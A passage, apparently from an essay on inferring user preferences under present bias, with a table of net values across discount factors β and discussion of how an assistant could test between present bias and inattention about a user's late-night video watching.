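|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | $8.57 | $8.00 | $0.57 |
| 0.9 | $7.71 | $8.00 | −$0.29 |
| 0.8 | $6.86 | $8.00 | −$1.14 |
| 0.7 | $6.00 | $8.00 | −$2.00 |

The net value changes sign at a β of about 0.93, and published average estimates of β for effort fall on both sides of that. An assistant that reported only "the user values late-night video" would hide that this conclusion depends on the β it assumed.

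Present bias may also be the wrong model, since the user may just lose track of time. The assistant could show a clock on randomly chosen nights. If the user then watches less, inattention is probably part of the explanation, although the clock might also make them feel guilty. While both models remain plausible, the assistant can look for an action that works reasonably well under either. If the user values the videos, pausing after each one to show the time delays them by a few seconds. Blocking the videos would cost the user 57 cents a night if β is 1, and save them $2 if β is 0.7 and the noon answer is the right standard.

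Even a precise estimate of β doesn't determine which answer the assistant should follow. So the assistant could show the user both answers and let them decide, but a user who decides at noon will probably favor the noon answer.
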